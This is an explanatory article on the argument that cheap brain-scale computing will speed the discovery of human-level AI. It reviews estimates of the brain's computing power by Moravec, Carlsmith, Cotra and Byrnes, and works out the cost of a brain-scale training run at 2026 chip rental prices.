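# Cheap Brain-Scale Computing and the Pace of AI Research

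## The argument from cheap computing and the terms it uses

The argument from cheap computing is a way of forecasting when researchers will build artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people at most intellectual work. The human brain is a physical system that does a finite amount of calculation. Supporters reason that once a comparable amount of calculation costs little, many researchers will be able to try many designs at that size and will find whatever algorithms are still missing by trial and error. This appeals to forecasters because the price of computing has fallen persistently for a century, while nobody knows how to predict an insight. If enough cheap trials can substitute for insight, forecasters can use the price trend to estimate roughly when human-level AI will arrive.

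### What an experiment is, and why most of them fail

A present-day AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed series of arithmetic steps that use them to turn an input into an output. Training means finding good values for the parameters. A program feeds the model examples, measures the error with a score called the loss, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process many thousands of times. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word).

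Training sets a network's parameters, but someone still has to choose the network's layout (its architecture), the data, the rule for adjusting the parameters, and the size of each adjustment (the learning rate). An experiment, or trial, is a training run or test that researchers use to learn whether changing one of these choices helps. VentureBeat described very small experiments that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy automated in March 2026. An AI agent alters the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for about five minutes on one graphics chip, and checks the loss on text not used in training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else. This process, in which a program or AI agent proposes changes, tests them and keeps the best, is called automated search. Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent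 ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, about one success in 35. Together, the 20 changes made the training of a somewhat larger model 11% faster.

Changes that specialists devise and publish also fail most of the time. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, under the same conditions and found that many brought no improvement. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test of 19 newer changes at the Chinese company Tencent. For each change, they trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, held everything else fixed, and scored the result on twelve standard tests. One run took about 16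 hours on eight chips. Seven changes made no detectable difference, six appeared to hurt and six appeared to help. Only two of the apparent improvements passed a stricter statistical test that allowed for the number of comparisons. Training with one of those two, HybridNorm, broke down at three billion parameters on all three attempts.

Some published gains were probably due to chance. The same model scores slightly differently each time it starts from different random values, and across 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false success is about 62%. Loss is a convenient measure, but it can mislead. In the Tencent runs, sigmoid attention left the loss only 2.4% above the baseline but lowered test accuracy by 16 percentage points. Narang and colleagues also suspected that many changes help only in the code and task where their inventors tried them. The standard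 design has also survived many earlier trials, which leaves less to gain.

Zhao and colleagues' failure rate is rough, since they picked their list of changes by hand and didn't tune each one separately. But if the true rate is anywhere near it, the number of trials a researcher can run matters a good deal. A trustworthy trial takes more than one run, because researchers have to repeat it to rule out luck.

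### Compute, brains and lifetimes

Compute is the amount of calculation used or available. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number done each second. Brain-scale compute is a rate of calculation estimated to match a human brain. Published estimates differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with 10^15 FLOP/s a common central value. Multiplying that rate by the number of seconds from birth to adulthood, a little over half a billion, gives lifetime compute, about 10^24 FLOP. Forecasters also call it the "lifetime anchor", after a section of Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discussed in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. A brain-scale run is a training run that uses about one lifetime of compute.

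The brain's rate of computation is easy to confuse with the total computation in a brain-scale run. One computer working at that rate would take as long to finish the run as a person takes to grow up, while a thousand would take a week or two. Researchers who want many such runs therefore need many brains' worth of hardware, which costs far more than a single "electronic brain." By a common rule of thumb (six FLOP per parameter per token), each of Tencent's 1.2-billion-parameter runs used about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 6,000 times less than a lifetime's total.

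Price-performance is the amount of compute that one dollar buys. AI companies use only part of their compute for the models the public sees. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, defines the final training run as the one that produces the released version of a model, as distinct from the experimental "derisking runs" before it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that were never released, so these figures do not isolate the cost of experiments. Some of the experiments are frontier-scale, meaning that they are a substantial fraction of the size of the largest current training runs.

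### Moravec's thesis and the condition of low price

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made an early and influential form of the argument. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) claimed that AI improves at the pace its researchers get faster machines. Much of his evidence came from computer vision. A machine doing one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could track a white line, 100 MIPS could follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS would be enough for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space. Programs that read printed text improved similarly. At 10 MIPS they depended on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, and past 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Better ideas arrived over the same years as better machines, so this correlation alone cannot show how much each contributed.

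Moravec's more telling evidence was a period when progress stalled. From 1960 to 1990 general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. Funding had tightened, the number of research groups had grown, and as prices fell, laboratories bought more and cheaper machines of the same speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and Moravec linked the sudden successes in reading, speech and driving to that change. Extrapolating the price trend, he forecast that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power, which he estimated at 100 million MIPS, in the 2020s.

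By 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because a supercomputer cost around twenty million dollars, would do the work of only one person, and was needed for physical simulations that no cheaper machine could handle. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once the "brain" cost about $1,000.

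Cheap computing matters for research as well as use, because a single sufficient machine permits only one full-size trial at a time, and any one trial will probably fail. Moravec credited progress in chess partly to "a handful of good ideas, culled by trial and error". He also considered chess an exception to the thirty-year stall, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. So "cheap" has to mean cheap relative to what somebody will pay. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and a buyer on that scale doesn't need to wait until brain-scale computing costs $1,000.

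### Shulman and Sandberg's formulation

Other writers made similar forecasts around the same time. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, went from estimates of the brain's processing power to a date for equivalent hardware and then to ways of creating the software, and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The clearest statement of the premises came later, from Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a talk at a philosophy conference in Munich. In paraphrase:

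1. Hardware will go on improving exponentially, and within several decades processing power beyond that of the human brain will be inexpensive.
2. If processing power at the human level were inexpensive, developers would probably have software for human-level AI within two decades.
3. Therefore human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

The date in the conclusion allows for cheap hardware arriving as late as 2040. If it arrives in the 2020s, the date Moravec gives, the same two-decade lag ends in the 2040s. The lag is only approximate, since *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a blog post about the talk, gives a gap of thirty years between cheap hardware and human-level AI.

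Shulman and Sandberg set out an argument they found in Moravec and others in order to examine it, so they should not be counted as plain advocates of it. In the same year, Shulman co-authored *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), which described AI as "primarily a software problem that will require new insight". Sandberg thought the hardware premise quite plausible. He noted that critics usually attack the software premise, arguing that owning a superb computer does not mean knowing how to program it.

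### What the software premise contains

Three claims describe how cheap processing power could lead to the missing software, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

The simplest argument is that cheaper compute leads to more experiments. If a laboratory can buy a total of B FLOP and each trial takes C FLOP, it can run B/C trials, so doubling price-performance doubles the number of trials if the budget and trial size stay the same. But a company may instead spend the whole gain on larger runs or on serving customers. Someone also has to think of each trial, write the code and read the result, and cheaper chips do not lower the cost of that work.

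Then experiments of an affordable size have to be informative. Moravec's thirty-year stall is the warning here. Machines of 1 MIPS became cheap and plentiful, and on his account the programs that ran on them were still too small to show which ideas were any good. The same worry applies to modern laboratories, which, as Epoch AI notes, often need a lot of compute just to test whether an algorithm scales well. At Tencent, all seven promising changes that finished training at three billion parameters still beat the baseline there, but their order changed, and the best of them had ranked only seventh at the smaller size. (With one run per change at the larger size, the new order is itself uncertain.)

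Supporters of the argument choose the brain's scale because people show that general intelligence is possible with that much computation. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes offers the brain as an existence proof of a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered. If he is right, a brain-scale run would be large enough to show that a correct design works. But researchers cannot infer from the brain's example how many wrong designs they might have to search through to find a correct one.

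The last and most disputed claim is that more experiments bring the missing algorithms sooner. Sandberg suspected that research has serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. A researcher often cannot design the next experiment until the last one has finished, and ten thousand people working for one year would probably not match one thousand working for ten. He pointed out that hardware had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Moravec's history somewhat weakens that comparison, since hardly any of the hardware growth reached AI programs in the first twenty of those years, but it does not rule out serial bottlenecks.

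Two measures help settle this dispute with numbers. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which gives a rate of discovery to compare with the number of trials. The elasticity of substitution is economists' measure of how easily one input, such as compute, can replace another, such as researchers' labour. If it is low, extra chips soon stop helping a laboratory that is short of people and ideas.

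### Two arguments that resemble this one

The argument from cheap computing is about finding methods that nobody has yet. People who expect compute to bring human-level AI often have a simpler argument in mind, the scaling argument, which holds that known methods are sufficient and companies need only make the final training run larger. It then hardly matters whether a run that size is cheap enough to repeat a thousand times, as long as one company can pay for it once. Evidence that larger models perform better supports the scaling argument but gives much less support to the argument from cheap computing. A person can consistently reject the scaling argument and still expect human-level AI soon after brain-scale runs become cheap.

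The other related argument is that AI systems will speed up AI research. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) describe programs that can replace people in almost every field, including AI research, and go on to design their successors. Writers on the subject call the result an intelligence explosion. This argument starts with AI that is already very capable, whereas the argument from cheap computing is meant to explain how human researchers build such AI. An intelligence explosion also doesn't require falling hardware prices. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a version in which automated researchers improve only the software and run it on existing hardware. The two arguments are connected if the software arrives long after the cheap hardware. There would then be a hardware overhang, meaning more compute already available than the new algorithm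 needs, so many copies of the AI could start work at once.

Karpathy's agent is partly an example of cheap computing and partly an example of AI doing research. It runs more trials because five minutes on a chip costs little, and it does work that a junior researcher would otherwise have done. Forecasters double-count its speed-up if they attribute all of it to cheap computing and then add it again as a gain from AI doing research.

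## How much computing matches a human brain

To predict when brain-scale computing will become cheap, forecasters need an estimate of how much computing matches a brain. Researchers cannot measure this directly, because nerve cells do not carry out arithmetic instructions as chips do, so they estimate what rate of arithmetic would let a computer perform as well as a brain. Some take one part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up the computing that job requires to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between brain cells and estimate how much arithmetic it takes to imitate each one. Published estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

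### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec scaled up from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres run from it to the brain, and each carries a signal about one small patch of the image, reporting an edge or a movement there. Programmers of robot vision had written code for much the same job, and it took them about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina gets through about ten images a second, so matching it takes

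10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second.

The whole brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina. Multiplying the computing needed to match the retina by 100,000 gives 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS. Moravec based his forecast for the 2020s on this figure.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that a human brain plays chess at a thirtieth of its full efficiency. This is weak support, because he had no separate measurement of that efficiency. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, he would have had to assume an efficiency of one in 300, which is no easier to rule out.

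Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), he pointed out that it is flat, highly optimised and repetitive, while the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is a dense three-dimensional network that may do far more computing. He also wanted to scale by the number of neurons rather than by volume. This would lower Moravec's figure to 10^12 or 10^13, since on Sandberg's own numbers the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but he mistakenly said it would raise the figure by a factor of ten or a hundred.

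Sandberg's other estimate started from the cortex instead of the retina. He grouped the cortex's neurons into around 10^8 columns of about 100 neurons each, and treated each column as one unit. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links between them. If each link carries about 100 spikes (electrical pulses) a second, and each spike takes one instruction to handle, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

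Moravec replied that counting spikes measures the wrong thing, because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." He defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons burden an organism about as much as one twice the size. But he conceded that relying on the retina could make the 10^14 estimate too high, since vision is so important that the retina may have evolved to be unusually tightly packed. The estimate could also be too low, because the rest of the brain does not have to be thin and transparent like the retina and may have evolved better designs.

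### Counting spikes and synapses

Two decades later, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on the question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compared four methods and gave most weight to the one Moravec disliked, which Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method. It assumes that a cell affects what a person can do only through the signals it sends to other cells, so a program that reproduced all the signals could leave out most of the biology.

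In a companion summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith starts with the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of how one spike affects the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. Multiplying spikes per second by FLOP per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

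A program must also work out when each of the brain's 10^11 neurons fires. The simplest rule, of the kind artificial neural networks use, takes 1 FLOP per neuron and might need to run every ten milliseconds, which comes to 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A more lifelike model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s in total. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents across the neuron's membrane, takes 1,200 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks this last model is overkill and treats Izhikevich's as a decent default.

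Some methods give much higher estimates. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the output of one very detailed simulated neuron, and the network needs about ten million FLOP per millisecond. If every neuron in the brain required that much, the total would be 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubts this figure, partly because such a large network may be an inefficient way to describe a neuron. He is less concerned about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. There are about as many glia as neurons, so even if each required as much computing as a neuron, they would only about double the total, which matters little in a range this wide.

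Carlsmith's second method scales up from the retina to the whole brain, as Moravec's did, but uses newer evidence. Biologists now know that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. For instance, it anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's 10^9. The brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. The newer models therefore imply 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain, against 10^12 to 10^15 from Moravec's starting point. Carlsmith gives the high figures little weight because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, or how much more computing they would need to model a full-sized retina.

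Carlsmith repeated the exercise for the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes, by comparing it with image-recognition programs. An efficient program needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten images a second. He then had to guess what fraction of the visual cortex does that job and how much more computing it would take to fully match human performance. His guesses, which he calls "very made-up", give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

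The two remaining methods are looser checks. The laws of physics limit a computer running on the brain's energy supply to about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP a second, though a brain need not compute in ordinary FLOP. The research group AI Impacts compared how fast brains and supercomputers move information, and estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP a second for the brain.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, given the right software, and that there is an under 10% chance that a computer needs more than 10^21. These are estimates of what would suffice. A better design than the brain's might need far less, and studying the brain could not reveal the minimum. He also warns that the people willing to talk to him probably leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus.

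### Running, training and evolving

All these figures are rates for running a finished system, and training one takes much more computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses as an example, takes about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

The brain offers its own estimate of the training cost, lifetime compute, because a child's brain runs while it learns. The age chosen for adulthood hardly matters: at 10^15 FLOP/s, eighteen years comes to 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP and thirty years to 9.5 × 10^23, both close to the usual 10^24. The rate matters enormously. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s becomes a range of roughly 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP for a lifetime, and a higher rate stretches it further. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, used a set of estimates that AI Impacts had collected, with a median of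 10^18 FLOP/s, so his eighteen-year childhood costs nearly 6 × 10^26 FLOP. (He equates that median with a Hodgkin-Huxley simulation of the brain, although the figures he cites for one multiply to about 10^17.)

Some forecasters think AI developers would also have to repeat the evolutionary search that produced the newborn brain. Carey takes his figures for that search from a 2012 paper by Shulman and Bostrom, who assumed 10^25 neurons alive at any time for a billion years, each requiring 1 to 10^10 FLOP per second. That comes to 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, at least 10^17 times the compute of one lifetime. Carey expects AI to need far less, because people can supply most of the learning algorithm with very little computing. This is a guess about how good researchers are at inventing algorithms, and the argument from cheap computing relies on the same guess. If researchers had to search as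 blindly as evolution did, cheap brain-scale runs would be of almost no use to them.

### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Cotra's draft report built on Carlsmith's work and used the lifetime estimate as one of four bases for a forecast. As Byrnes describes it in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, she started from 10^24 FLOP and multiplied it by a factor centred on 1,000, to allow for machines that learn less efficiently than people. That puts the middle of her estimate at 10^27 FLOP.

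One of Cotra's reasons for the factor was that many AI models already train on far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Carey gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, which played about 2.5 million games of Go before it became superhuman. At an hour a game, that is nearly 300 years of non-stop play. Cotra's other reason was that human inventions tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run as their natural counterparts, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

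Byrnes rejects the factor, but only on the assumption that human intelligence depends on an undiscovered learning algorithm quite unlike today's neural networks. A program running that algorithm should learn from about as little data as a person does. He also argues that Cotra counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 describes what a chip would need to imitate neurons and so already includes the inefficiency of chips.

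Byrnes thinks the right factor is well below 1. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes vastly longer. He argues that counting spikes and synapses estimates how much computing the second approach needs. In his example, 30 neurons wired in a loop send a wave of activity around it, and a programmer who understood what the loop was for could replace it with one line of code that computes a sine wave.

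Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She doubted that a model small enough to train on so little compute would be capable enough. She also noted that several companies could already have paid for such a training run by 2019, yet none had produced an AI that capable. Byrnes answers that they could not have run an algorithm that had not been invented. That is a fair reply, but it means the anchor only estimates when the hardware is sufficient, not how long it takes to invent the algorithm.

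The factor of 1,000 makes the search more expensive for researchers looking for the algorithm by trial and error, and it can also lead them to reject a correct design. If the design needs 10^27 FLOP before it works, a researcher who tests it with a brain-scale run of 10^24 FLOP may see nothing special and discard it.

### What memory adds

A computer also has to store what the brain has learned. Moravec assumed one byte (eight bits) for each of 10^14 synapses, and Sandberg agreed that modelling experience supported this. The total is 100 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP a second, which matches the central estimate for the brain. But it has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing 100 terabytes would take 1,250 H100s. The newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so it would take about 350.

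Moravec did not foresee this gap. He believed that computers had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS of speed, and his estimate for the brain fit that ratio, at 100 million megabytes and 100 million MIPS. By that rule, an H100 should have about 1,000 terabytes of memory, over ten thousand times what it has. Carlsmith notes that Izhikevich's simulation of a whole brain would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the brain's wiring at every time step.

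The memory shortage matters more for using a brain-like AI than for training one. A laboratory already needs about a thousand chips of that speed to finish a brain-scale training run within a week or two, so memory sets a minimum cluster size without adding to the total arithmetic. This assumes that the work divides well among chips. The figure of one byte per synapse may also be far too high.

### Whether one gaming card is enough

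The lowest serious estimate of the hardware also comes from Byrnes (2023). In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. He assumes that researchers have known the algorithm for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

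He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes and lowers the estimate. He thinks 10^14 synapses is more likely than 10^15 and that 1 FLOP per spike is enough, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. He expects that running the brain's algorithm directly, rather than simulating neurons, would reduce this by perhaps another factor of 100, so he regards 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. The card performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, slightly below that limit.

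Byrnes admits he offers no justification for the factor of 100, but he later added a suggestive example. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program run at full speed on a PC a thousand times faster, while rougher imitations that still played the games well had run on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The comparison slightly overstates his case, because the programmers could see what each game was supposed to do, and nobody can yet say what the cortex is supposed to do.

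His argument about memory is bolder. A large language model of 2022 stored much of people's grammar, vocabulary and general knowledge. He assumes that this knowledge takes up about a tenth of the cortex and compresses to 10^10 bits, so the whole cortex would hold ten times as much, or roughly 10 gigabytes. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. This implies that the brain uses about a thousand synapses for each bit, perhaps because synapses also take part in calculations.

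This estimate has held up less well. It assumes that the language models of 2022 already had the knowledge that human-level language requires. In 2024 Byrnes raised his limit from 10 to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The card has only 24 gigabytes, so an AI that needed the full 100 would not fit, but Byrnes kept his original odds. He also acknowledged that a system may need far more storage while it learns than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many ideas that turn out to be wrong. This makes training on a single card, in particular, less plausible.

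Another objection is that memory access may be too slow. The card can fetch about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. If the AI's knowledge fills 10 gigabytes, that is fast enough to read all of it 100 times a second. But if each of 10^14 spikes a second needed its own byte from memory, the job would take 100 cards. Jacob Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics cards, because of memory rather than arithmetic. As Byrnes reports the argument, compressing knowledge makes it slower to use, so an AI can't have both a small memory and a low FLOP count. Byrnes replies that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, stores its knowledge compactly and still uses only about a tenth as much arithmetic on a step of text as the matching part of the cortex uses on a thought. His reply depends on his guess that a step of text and a thought are comparable pieces of thinking.

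Byrnes points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much computing as a year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with the ratio of several hundred million that the AI forecaster Holden Karnofsky gave for AI systems. If the human ratio applied, he argues, people could train a comparable AI from scratch on hardware too common to trace. But an AI that needed the full 10^14 FLOP/s would take about twenty years to train on one card. Training on a single card would be practical for research only if Byrnes's unproven factor of 100 is real, which would cut the time to two or three months.

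Other forecasters expected much higher requirements. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first one was demonstrated. If his own estimate is wrong, Byrnes thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will have missed some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computing, and made up for it with bigger machines.

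### How far the date moves

The date when brain-scale computing becomes cheap depends on how much computing a brain is estimated to require and how fast prices fall. Carey reports that the price of a given amount of compute fell tenfold every 4 years over the long run, but only tenfold about every 12 years on the trend leading up to 2018. Each tenfold increase in the estimate therefore delays that date by 4 to 12 years. The table shows the shift for each estimate, relative to the date when 10^15 FLOP/s counts as cheap.

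| Estimate | Rate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime compute (FLOP) | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 10^22 | 8 to 24 years earlier |
| Moravec; Byrnes, upper limit | 10^14 | 10^23 | 4 to 12 years earlier |
| Central value | 10^15 | 10^24 | none |
| Sandberg, from columns | 10^16 | 10^25 | 4 to 12 years later |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 10^26 | 8 to 24 years later |
| Carey, median of collected estimates | 10^18 | 10^27 | 12 to 36 years later |

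The two ends of Carlsmith's range are thus 16 to 48 years apart. Cotra's factor of 1,000 would delay a sufficient training run by another 12 to 36 years on any row, and Byrnes's factor of 100, if it exists, would make it possible 8 to 24 years earlier. A bigger budget has the same effect as cheaper chips, so a laboratory that paid 100 times as much for each run could start 8 to 24 years sooner.

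## What a brain-scale training run costs

A laboratory that rents its chips pays by the hour, so the cost of a training run depends on how many chip-hours it takes:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

The peak is the manufacturer's figure for the chip's maximum arithmetic speed. Training runs fall well short of it because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

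Suppose a run needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the central estimate of lifetime compute. A chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s that achieves 40% of it performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The run takes about 208,000 chip-hours and costs $417,000 at $2 per chip-hour. A thousand such chips would finish it in just under nine days. The cost depends as much on the share of peak achieved as on the rental price. At 30% of peak the same run costs $556,000, and at 50% it costs $333,000.

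### The same run at late-2026 rents

The chip in this example is close to Nvidia's H100, but by late 2026 few people could rent one for $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the hourly price was $2.74 in actual transactions, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53. For the newer B300, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives $7.19 an hour in late November 2026, down from $7.72 at the end of October but well above the $4.55 of a year earlier. The B300's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.5 times the H100's, so the same run takes 83,000 B300 hours. The table assumes throughout that chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

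| Chip and hourly rent | Cost of 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Cost of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 (the example) | $417,000 | $1.4 million |
| H100 at $2.74 (transactions, October 2026) | $571,000 | $1.9 million |
| H100 at $3.53 (advertised, October 2026) | $735,000 | $2.5 million |
| B300 at $4.55 (November 2025) | $379,000 | $1.3 million |
| B300 at $7.19 (November 2026) | $599,000 | $2.0 million |

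At these rental prices, a calculation costs about the same on the B300 as on the H100. The cost of the run on the B300 rose 58% within a year. Even so, a full lifetime of compute costs around $2 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The bigger uncertainty is still how much computation it takes to match the brain. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates, the run would cost between about $19,000 and $190 million at the H100's transaction price.

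These rents are approximate. S&P Global Energy, which began publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips in December 2026, notes that rents vary with the provider, the type of service and the contract as well as the chip. Most prices are also not public. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that customers rent most capacity on privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, and that the big AI laboratories sign for four or five years at a time. A laboratory with an old contract may pay much less than the table suggests, while a small group that wants a thousand chips for nine days may pay more or be unable to find them.

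### Testing a forecast that runs will get cheaper

In 2025 a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that a 3 × 10^23 FLOP run cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 in five years. The commenter took these low costs as a reason to expect a new approach to AI within ten years, even if language models stall.

The starting figure is about half the $417,000 in the worked example. Training with 8-bit numbers is one way to reach it, because an H100 processes them about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At $2 an hour per H100 and 40% of the 8-bit peak speed, the run costs $208,000.

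A fall from $200,000 to $30,000 in five years means that a dollar buys 46% more compute each year, which is close to the latest measured trend. Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, and found that performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Without adjusting for inflation, which the commenter presumably didn't do, the growth was 45%. At that rate the $200,000 run would cost $31,000 after five years.

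The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the trend rests on only twelve quarters of very uneven growth. Performance per dollar grew just 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within about a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecast fitted to the first half of the data alone would have put the price at about $150,000 in five years. Epoch AI had earlier estimated slower growth over a longer period, with performance per dollar doubling every 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. On those trends, the run would cost about $49,000 and $37,000 respectively. So $30,000 is a reasonable but somewhat optimistic forecast.

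Rents have since risen. With 8-bit numbers, the run cost about $285,000 on an H100 in October 2026, when the forecast implied less than $137,000. To reach $30,000 by the middle of 2030, the price would now have to fall by nearly half every year. Epoch's series does not show this rise because it ends in 2025 and uses chip purchase prices. It is still the better guide to the long run, since rents can't stay far above the cost of providing the chips unless something stops other companies from adding more.

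If the 49% trend continues, prices will fall tenfold in just under six years, which is towards the fast end of the 4 to 12 years that Carey reported.

### Where cheaper compute comes from

Most of the measured gain comes from better chips. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, with the P100 of 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. A dollar spent on an H100 or the closely related H200 bought only about 25% more performance at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023. Most of the saving therefore comes in jumps, when buyers replace their chips.

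Using shorter numbers is a separate source of savings. A chip that stores each number in 8 bits rather than 16 moves half as much data and can do about twice as many operations a second, but it rounds more coarsely, which can disrupt training. Epoch's measure multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits, so it stays roughly the same after this switch. The cost formula counts FLOP, so the saving comes on top of Epoch's 49%. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) also misses this saving because it tracks 32-bit arithmetic throughout. According to its notes, modern training usually runs faster at lower precision. But each halving of the number of bits provides a saving only once, and few halvings are left below 8.

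Larger production should also lower chip prices, because the cost of designing a chip and equipping a factory is spread over more units. The evidence is thin. Epoch estimates that the price of an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, while Nvidia and its suppliers greatly increased their output of AI chips. But competition from Nvidia's own newer models could equally explain that decline.

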